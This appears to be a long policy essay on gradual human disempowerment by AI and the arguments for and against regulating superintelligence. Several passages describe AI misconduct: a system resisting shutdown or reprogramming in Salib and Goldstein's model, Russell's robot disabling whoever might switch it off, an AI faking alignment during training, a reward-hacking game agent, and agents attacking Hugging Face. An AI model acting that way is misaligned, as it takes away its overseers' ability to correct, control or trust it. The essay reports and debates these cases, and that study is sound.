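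Culture has had a safeguard against harmful ideas because the people who made it also had to live by it. A belief that left its followers poor or childless tended to die out with them. An AI system that spreads such a belief doesn't suffer the consequences, so ideas that are bad for people could spread further than they do now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that is mostly critical of the theory, accepts this point but argues that people will keep control of culture because they are its customers. On this view, people who fall for addictive AI products will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well. This argument has some force, but only if people can tell what harmed them and still have most of the money.

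The state would be the hardest place for people to regain influence. Politicians may first ask AI what a law means, then which law to pass, and eventually have it write and apply the law, until ministers are signing texts they could not have written or checked. Rulers have also needed soldiers and police to obey them, and revolutions have succeeded when enough soldiers refused, which machines might not do.

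When people lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder to regain it in the others. Voters who lost their jobs to AI would normally elect a government that promised to tax it. But companies that profit from AI can fund campaigns and shape the news to win policies that raise their profits, and then spend those profits on more influence. Meanwhile, people may grow used to AI making decisions and stop objecting. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects could make the loss of human influence effectively irreversible.

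### A state that no longer needs its workers

Citizens could lose bargaining power while their government grew richer. Suppose a country taxes wages and AI profits at 30% and has no other revenue, and one company earns half of the AI profits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 900 billion | 100 billion |
| Total AI profits | 100 billion | 1,900 billion |
| Tax revenue | 300 billion | 600 billion |
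| Revenue lost if half the workers strike for a year | 135 billion (45%) | 15 billion (2.5%) |
| Revenue lost if the largest AI company leaves | 15 billion (5%) | 285 billion (47.5%) |

Suppose the workers threaten that strike unless the government spends 60 billion on hospitals. Before the change, refusing would cost the government 135 billion, so it would do better to give in. After the change, refusing would cost only 15 billion, so it would do better to refuse, even though it would have twice as much money and could more easily afford the hospitals. The largest AI company, however, could then demand concessions worth up to 285 billion a year.

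The example leaves out elections. A government that refuses a popular demand may be voted out, whatever its sources of revenue. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes the wider danger seriously but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so important. The main evidence for the link comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources and often give their citizens little say. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post about the theory, asks for more concrete evidence than these states provide.

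Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norwegians still pay taxes on their wages and staff the ministries and the army, so Norway's example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens' taxes or work.

### Giving decisions to whoever decides better

People can also give up control one decision at a time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts with the example of driving, which people may soon rarely do because AI drives better. It argues that if AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, or merely faster or cheaper, people will hand over most decisions in which competence matters. AI could also use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody had offered it. Humans would eventually lose control of the future,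 which would then go badly by human standards. The argument doesn't depend on manipulation, because people could lose control by handing over enough decisions voluntarily.

AI Impacts replies that people already own software far superior to them, which makes many decisions for them without disempowering them. A navigation app plans the route, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore the app. This is a good reply as long as people set their own goals and delegate only how to reach them. It gets weaker if they also ask AI what goals to pursue, or can no longer tell whether it achieved them.

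AI Impacts quotes an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that illustrates that second difficulty. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has many applicants, and he can't tell from interviews or trial periods which of them would look after his interests. He has good reason to hand over the company, since he can't run it himself, but he may never be able to judge whether to take it back.

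Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation can also weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course. A minister might keep the legal power to overrule an AI system but have no staff left who could advise when to use it.

### Measures to protect human influence

Governments would first need to know whether human influence was shrinking. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the changes may be too subtle to detect before people have given up their authority. Even for military systems, researchers lack a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. The research priorities the paper takes from Kulveit and colleagues include distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised.

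Possible indicators include labour's share of national income, the amount that AI systems spend without a person's approval, and how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. Each can be misleading. For example, officials who never overrule a system may have given up, or the system may have stopped making mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki rate human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but they acknowledge that such a rating doesn't show how influence is distributed. The rating could stay high while a few hundred people had nearly all the influence.

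**Taxes** on AI could pay people directly or subsidise human work. In the invented country, workers' pay after tax falls from 630 billion to 70 billion. Raising the tax on AI profits to about 60% would replace the whole loss without cutting the government's budget, and the AI companies would still keep 770 billion, eleven times what they kept before the change. But the payments would depend on a government that no longer needed the people it was paying and had to worry that its largest taxpayer might leave.

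**Limits on AI in particular roles** would reserve some decisions for people. A law might require a human judge in criminal trials or a human officer's approval for an attack. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes that people deliberate on all high-impact government decisions, even where AI would decide better. Sahoo argues that people will lose the ability to govern if they stop practising it. The paper also proposes constitutionally protected budgets for bodies that work on long-term problems. It recommends barriers such as capital controls and limits on corporate political speech to stop economic power from turning into political power.

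Sahoo expects AI to draw officials' attention to whatever is most visible and emotional. Repeated crises then use up the money and staff an institution needs to plan ahead, until it can no longer challenge what AI recommends. In his simulations, milder safeguards only delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Those figures describe an imagined society after AGI, so they are weak evidence about timing. The mechanism is more believable, because an agency that has outsourced its computing for a decade may no longer employ anyone who could take the work back.

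Protecting human roles means accepting some inefficiency, which competitors may refuse to do. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that keeping people, firms and countries from using better AI would take more coordination, and more intrusive rules, than preventing its development. That would be a reason to support a ban on superintelligence instead of protected roles. But this objection applies mainly to business and war, where a rival gains directly by automating. A country can insist on human judges, for example, for a long time without falling behind.

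**Stronger democratic processes** would help voters keep up with faster decisions. Sahoo suggests permanent forums where people from different regions, sectors and generations discuss what they value. AI would supply information but not conclusions.

**AI delegates** would read draft laws, negotiate with companies and raise objections on behalf of individuals. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing them, but delegates would probably not be enough, because companies and states would have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces more expensive lawyers, but those lawyers are human and the plaintiff's lawyer may outwit them. A cheap AI system might almost never outwit a costly one. A company's AI systems could also share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal delegates would work for people who want different things.

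### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court. Lawmakers in several American states want to ensure that AI systems never become legal persons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

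Most sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood are worried about something other than disempowerment. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the Ohio bill is meant to stop people from blaming AI for what they do with it. The Oklahoma sponsor, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and covers the weather as well as AI. Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, came closest to expressing a fear of disempowerment when she said, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences."

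The laws could still affect who holds power. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, explains that the Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability. The property ban matters most here because whatever an AI earned would belong to a person or a company, however much of the economy it ran. But a company that AI runs in practice could own unlimited property, provided that a human held the title of director and signed the papers. Declaring AI non-conscious does not protect human influence, because AI can replace workers whether or not it is conscious.

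Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, objects that the laws settle a scientific question for good. In one survey, the median AI researcher gave a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost would let the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. This is sensible for the question of consciousness, but it has a drawback for someone who fears disempowerment, because AI and the companies that sell it may have much more influence over legislators by the time they vote on renewal.

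### The case for giving AI some rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead propose letting AGIs make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongful harm, as companies can. They aim to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings.

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI system that has somewhat different goals from people's, plans strategically and has at least moderate power. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. If it shares 40% of the developer's goals, the developer gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The system can therefore expect to be shut down or reprogrammed, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is each side's best choice regardless of what the other does, even though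 both would prefer peace.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5, and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (5 instead of 3) or aggressive (1 instead of 0), so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the more obvious legal remedies would fail. Threats of punishment hardly deter a system that already expects to be shut down. Giving AI a right not to be shut down would take as much from people as it gave AI, and people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it. A peace treaty alone would also fail, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue over the breach.

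Small contracts can work because courts can enforce them and both parties gain. For example, people might supply computing power and receive a cure for a cancer. If billions of such deals raised each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 10, attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 5 would be a mistake. It would still make sense to attack a partner who was about to attack, so with these numbers trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein also say their proposal is not a panacea.

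The proposal is meant to prevent violent conflict, but it could make gradual disempowerment worse. AI systems that kept their earnings could buy land, companies and political influence, which a ban on AI property would prevent. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. Even if AI were better at everything, its time might be too valuable to spend on some tasks, so people could still do those. But that work would not necessarily pay enough to live on.

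On the other hand, rights would make it possible to give AI legal duties. A system with its own money could pay damages or taxes, and would have something to lose. Whether that is worth the risk depends largely on which danger is nearer. Rights make more sense if an AI system is likely to fight for its survival, while a ban on AI property makes more sense if AI is obedient but steadily taking over the economy.

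### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would correct it. People would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

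Jedlička thinks people could change course before very powerful AI arrives. He calls this a social singularity, a break in society caused by the expectation of such AI. If enough people believe machines are about to displace them, they may act in ways that prevent it, much as a warning can prove false because people heeded it. They would not all need to act together. Some would become attached to AI or make their living from it, others would fight it, and the European Union, China and the United States would probably take different paths. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent.

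This is a good objection to treating the process as inevitable, but a weaker one to regulation, because laws are one way a society reacts. The warnings of Kulveit and colleagues might even help cause the reaction Jedlička expects.

Jedlička's examples also show why timing matters. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the machines. The screenwriters had power because studios needed scripts, and a strike works only while someone needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces with AI could contain a revolt, so they would not count on late resistance. Differences between countries may not last if those that automate more grow richer and stronger than the rest. Jedlička grants that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them, that governments might suppress the unrest, and that people could still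 lose control permanently.

### Who would be left with power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that people have income besides wages. Humans own the companies, and if AI earns no wages, everything it produces belongs to the owners. Even if AI did earn wages, developers could make so many copies that competition would drive its pay down to the cost of running it. A government could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

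The notes concede that only a small fraction of people own much capital. A state could spread ownership by giving everyone shares in a fund that tracks the whole market. But such a fund may be hard to design if technology changes the economy so fast that the most valuable companies did not exist a few years earlier. Both remedies also depend on the state continuing to act for its citizens.

According to the notes, if AI reliably does what its users want, presidents and heads of AI companies will have truthful advisers to warn them that they are about to lose control. There are only a few dozen such people, so they should be able to agree on limits. By the notes' estimate, everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands.

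Defenders of the theory reply that a system can be "aligned" with what its developer wants without serving humanity as a whole, and that obedient systems controlled by rival companies and states could still push people aside. The critical notes themselves describe a plausible version of this scenario. About twenty companies compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and cautious investors control a shrinking share of the economy. This would require AI to stay slightly misaligned for many years. According to the notes, this is doubtful because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be much more seriously misaligned.

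If the critics are right that obedient AI would leave a small elite in charge, most people would lose their influence, even though this would not count as human disempowerment as defined here. Taxes on AI profits and stronger democratic processes would help against both outcomes, so a legislator can support them without deciding which is more likely. Denying AI the right to own property, however, would do nothing about an elite that owned all the AI.

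The notes also suggest waiting, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help. This is a reasonable argument against expensive restrictions now, but a much weaker one against measuring human influence or keeping skilled people in public institutions, since a later response would depend on both.

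## The case against regulating on this ground

Most opponents of these proposals accept that laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products should apply to AI. They object only when lawmakers restrict AI because humans might lose power to it. Some think this loss will not happen. Others think the restrictions would cost too much, or would themselves take power away from most people.

### Capability without power

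Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, made the most developed version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. For example, a system that designs excellent bridges has no power over a city until somebody lets it approve the plans and spend the money.

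People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will inevitably gain power, so they try to ensure that it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in that method. They want institutions to withhold power from AI systems, however capable the systems become, and they think this is feasible because people with AI tools can do nearly anything that AI can do alone. Chess is an exception, since a human partner now adds almost nothing to the machine, but they expect few important tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here, because a system that could talk its overseers into anything could talk them into giving it power.

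They also expect society to adopt AI slowly. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners had put electric motors where their steam engines used to be. The gains came once they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI is likely to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because letting them learn by trial and error would have caused crashes.

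Slow adoption gives people time to work out how to supervise AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and strict limits on what each system may access to having a human approve every decision. The human would end up approving without looking, or lose out to a competitor who skipped the check. They expect much of human work to become supervision of this kind. They also expect companies to want it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit.

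They admit that social media companies went the other way, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's product. This seriously weakens their optimism about gradual disempowerment, which would be at least as hard to trace. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest motive to let machines decide.

One reply is that supervision is a job like any other. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything humans can do, and do it better. Companies can already pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train a model on the recordings, and theahura sees no reason why managing other AI systems should be an exception. This is a factual disagreement that time will probably settle. Even if theahura is right, people could still refuse to give AI supervisory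 jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on that refusal at least as much as on any limit to what AI can do.

### How the normal-technology view has met the advances of 2026

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the announcement in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google had published neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing software. But Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues accepted that agents can increasingly work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck.

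Narayanan gave a fuller answer in July, in a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul called *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team had found that the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Standard tests don't show whether an agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks always succeeds at the same 70%, or has a 30% chance of failing at any task. In the first case, a company can safely give it the tasks it succeeds at. In the second, somebody has to check everything it does.

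Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano that autumn have made this claim harder to defend. But computers can check the answers in mathematics, and Narayanan expects AI to do best at that kind of work.

He added that the theory holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. In September Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research work AI now does, and some readers took it as a sign that such a break was near. Narayanan replied that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process. Many software companies now have AI write almost all their code but still need engineers to decide what to build and answer for the result. He thinks this dependence on humans slows AI research and keeps people in control of it.

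A closed loop, in which AI develops better AI without people, would end that dependence. Narayanan considers the loop a much better target for regulation than compute limits or definitions of superintelligence. This brings him close to the British campaigners, whose draft bill prohibits the unsupervised automation of AI research. An earlier joint statement, Kapoor (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, also called for independent audits and for keeping AI from autonomously controlling critical systems. (*AI 2027* is a well-known scenario in which AI gets out of control within a few years.)

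The computer scientist Cal Newport makes no such concession. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that larger language models won't lead to it, and that futurists have been promising self-improving machines since the 1960s. If he is right, a ban confined to superintelligence would be pointless but would impose almost no burden, because no company can make what it forbids. Nearly all the burden of the proposed laws would come from their rules for weaker systems.

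### Would AI want power?

Other sceptics accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that it would try to take control. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They said humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and AI didn't evolve that way.

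Stuart Russell answered LeCun in an online debate that year. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, and a person who might switch it off. If the robot can disable that person first, its best plan is to do so, however small the chance that the person would have interfered. It would do this because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, not because it wants to dominate anyone. LeCun replied that only a very foolish developer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and he has since proposed building them into AI as fixed constraints on its actions. By this point the two were arguing about engineering. Russell thinks nobody knows how to write safeguards that a more intelligent machine could not get around, while LeCun expects developers to work it out as they go.

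In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts looks for holes in the argument without rejecting it. Grace first examines the claim that advanced AI will pursue goals. A system that always did whatever best served one fixed goal would have a reason to control everything, since anything might turn out to be useful. But a system can pursue a goal much less thoroughly. In Grace's example, a simple thermostat switches on the heating, a better one also opens the windows, and an extreme one might buy up research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Customers would have little use for the extreme thermostat, and employers usually prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI system might therefore run a supermarket chain as a good manager would, without considering what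 else it could seize to raise profits.

Another gap in the argument is how closely an AI's values must match human ones. People's values differ, so a slightly misaligned AI might be no worse a ruler than another person. Training by example may bring an AI's values close enough. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI system trained on photographs almost never leaves it out. Grace sees an important exception in a system that understands it is in training and only pretends to share its developers' goals, because its real goals could be almost anything.

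In 2022, Grace imagined that customers might mostly want systems that turn one kind of content into another, such as a description into a picture. Companies now sell agents that pursue goals for hours, so that part of the argument has weakened. The doubt about extreme single-mindedness remains. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same targets, because that scored more points than finishing the race. They think such agents would more often be useless than dangerous in the real world. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before trusting it with anything important.

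Advocates of regulation worry that a system could pass such tests by deceiving the people who run them. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look for signs of it by examining the inside of a model and by using other AI. Nobody can fully establish whether these methods will work on much more capable systems until such systems exist.

### What a ban would cost

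The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders and Casar bill on the day they announced it, almost three weeks before they released the text. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also expects China would keep advancing AI, so America would lose its lead and the danger would remain.

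Castro gives no figures, but a simple invented example shows what the argument over cost depends on. Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits worth 100 if companies built it now and all went well, and that waiting a year would reduce their value to 95. If building it now carries a 10% risk of losing everything, the expected benefit is 90. Waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to about 5%, since 95% of 95 is roughly 90. If the risk is only 1% to begin with, building now is worth 99, and no gain in safety could justify the delay. (A catastrophe would also destroy what people already have. The example leaves this out, and it favours waiting.)

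ITIF and its opponents disagree mostly about facts, namely how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. They also disagree about what people would have to give up. Aguirre thinks weaker AI could provide nearly all the benefits, and the bill would permanently forbid only superintelligence. Castro's criticism applies more directly to the bill's pause on advanced AI.

The Free State Foundation (2026), an American free-market think tank, objected in April to a Senate bill that could lead to licences for AI. It argued that established developers might cope with the expense but their products would fall behind foreign ones, and that start-ups would fare even worse. A legislature can reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting smaller companies. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An exemption based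 on revenue carries some risk, because a small company could in principle build a dangerous model.

President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, mainly on the ground that America must win the race to superintelligence. Fortune notes that his resistance puts him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, three of the people the rules would bind. Some Democrats also oppose slowing down. Liccardo (2026), a congressman from California, argues in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* that no regulation will stop AI development, and would rather address the job losses it may cause.

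### Rules that concentrate power

Opponents of regulation suspect that the heads of AI companies ask for rules on AI out of self-interest. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a few companies of using fear to keep everyone else away from the technology. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, says that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Stratechery's *Technology and Society* describes Amodei's plan for slowing development as "mostly geared to political control of AI". These suspicions are a good reason to check which companies a proposed law would help. They don't show that the danger is imaginary, and they hardly apply to Russell or Sanders, who have no AI product to protect.

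In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government that sets out to keep dangerous AI from spreading will need more and more control. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Rivals can match a leading model within months, so restricting the company that built it achieves little. The government would next have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable models, then every new release, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent to enriched uranium, and that once governments had these powers, they would want to use them on later technologies too.

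The history of the internet gives opponents of such regulation some support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a worrying example of state control. Even an administration that opposes oversight may be willing to use its power over AI companies.

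How much surveillance a law would need depends largely on how much computing power triggers it. Very few companies could afford to reach Aguirre's limits on compute, so inspectors could monitor only them. Yudkowsky and Soares would require monitoring for anyone with more than eight leading chips, about as many as a single powerful server holds. That would include universities and many ordinary businesses. People who want a stricter ban because they consider the risk so grave would therefore need the state to monitor far more people.

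Yoshua Bengio, who favours licensing, warned in a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy* that control over very advanced AI could give a few people enough power to threaten democracy. He still supports regulation, because a company that won the race without any rules could have just as much power and would answer to nobody. The internationally supervised laboratories he proposed to the Senate are also meant to keep any single group from controlling the most capable systems. Supporters of prohibition can add that a ban creates no privileged owners of superintelligence, because nobody is licensed to build it, though it does give the state more power to inspect and punish.

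The two sides partly disagree about which loss of power people could undo. Citizens have overthrown many oppressive governments. If they could do so again, a heavy-handed regulator is less frightening than a superintelligence nobody can remove. But a government with a monopoly on advanced AI might be just as hard to remove, especially if its police and soldiers were machines.

### Resilience instead of restriction

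Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. When the first computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies learned to fix faults faster and to pay people who found them. Programs that search for security flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders at least as much as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI to give schools, hospitals and power companies similar help, and they want laboratories that make DNA to screen orders better. They expect these measures to cost much less than trying to stop AI from spreading, and to keep working even if a cheaper training method suddenly made restrictions useless. They admit that governments have invested little in resilience so far, because it requires many agencies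 to cooperate, while giving an order to a few AI companies is simple.

Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson finds their account of the economy convincing but thinks that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this may justify extraordinary rules. They reply that a measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, if it restricts people because of harm that has not happened, burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm, or avoids the normal democratic process.

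The Sanders and Casar bill does better on this test than one might expect. It concerns harm that has not happened, but Kapoor and Narayanan are thinking of criminals who misuse a company's product. If a system escapes and acts on its own, the company that built it is the obvious party to hold responsible. If the bill passes both houses of Congress, it will also have gone through the normal democratic process.

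Resilience also offers less protection against disempowerment than against crime. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack, but humanity could not, by definition, recover from a lasting loss of control. Resilience can help only beforehand, by making it harder for an AI system to break into the computers and institutions it would need. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their measures could backfire. Making powerful AI widely available would stop a few companies from controlling it, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They call this tension inescapable and choose to guard against the danger they think more likely.

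### Does the fear distract from present harms?

Many critics think that talk of losing control distracts from harm that AI already does. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety fears dominate public debate about once a year. This happened in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha argues that words like "superintelligence" misdirect both public concern and the law. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the idea to 1990s science fiction and call it a scandal that it still shapes the debate. Duncan worries more about cheap AI-assisted attacks on fragile infrastructure.

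Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the charge that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

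This counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI. It is much weaker evidence about legislators' time and regulators' budgets, which are limited. A parliament that spends a month defining superintelligence can't spend that month on discrimination in hiring. Some politicians do work on both kinds of harm. Three months before the bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders introduced one to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the money into a public fund. Some remedies would also help against both, such as a duty to report incidents or protection for whistleblowers.

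### Acting on a speculative risk

When Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, they mean that research could show the risk to be zero. They think it may be like the risk that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. In early 2025 astronomers put that chance at about 2%, but the asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because no measurement today can establish what governments will decide years from now.

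Some opponents of such regulation also object to multiplying the size of the catastrophe by an estimate of its probability, as in the invented example about delay. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, but there are no earlier superintelligences to draw on, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. These opponents add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer measures that help whether or not the fears prove right, such as early warning systems and more research into how AI fails.

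Supporters of the ban draw the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In a statement quoted by Fortune, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The asteroid comparison also has a weakness, because astronomers could measure YR4's path without bringing it closer, while researchers may be unable to find out how a superintelligence behaves without building one.

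Better evidence about deception, persuasion or the speed of adoption would narrow many of these disagreements, but it would not settle who has to prove their case while the evidence is still poor. Russell puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the law does with a new drug, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on the government, as courts do when a state wants to restrict what people may publish.

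## Whether losing control would be bad if people were treated well

Better evidence would also not settle whether disempowerment would be bad if people lived well under it. Many advocates of regulation assume it would be. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, and Paul Christiano told his Toronto audience that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. But when people explain why they fear losing control, they usually mention poverty, oppression or extinction, and an AI system that cared about people would cause none of these.

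Suppose an AI system governs the world. Everyone is rich, healthy and safe, and chooses their own work, friends and religion. The AI asks people what they would like and usually provides it, but nobody can ever replace it, overrule it or change its aims. Of Bales's three forms of disempowerment, these people are completely disenfranchised but not incapacitated, and whether they are dominated is debatable. Anyone who thinks that only well-being matters should welcome this society, since its people live better than anyone ever has.

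### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles to what a person does, from positive liberty, being one's own master. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper on AI and freedom, describes a third conception, republican liberty, whose supporters think Berlin's distinction overlooks an important kind of unfreedom. A slave whose master never gives an order meets no obstacles but is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

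Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republican liberty, defines freedom as non-domination. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. In one of his examples, Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes. But law and custom let him stop her whenever he chooses, so what she can do depends on his mood. Pettit connects freedom to dignity, saying that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

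Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that computers might keep people as pets "if we're lucky", and Sparrow replies that nobody should want to be a pet. A well-kept dog eats better than most wild animals, but its owner still decides whether it has puppies. Meckien (2024), in *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, summarises a talk in which Sparrow drew on Pettit to argue that superintelligence would be disastrous even if developers made it friendly.

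This argument may be too broad. It implies that a loving God would dominate believers, yet few of them wish that God had less power. A believer could answer that people did not build God, but how a power arose doesn't settle whether people living under it are free. Believers probably accept God's power because they trust that God will stay good. They take this on faith, whereas AI developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will stay good.

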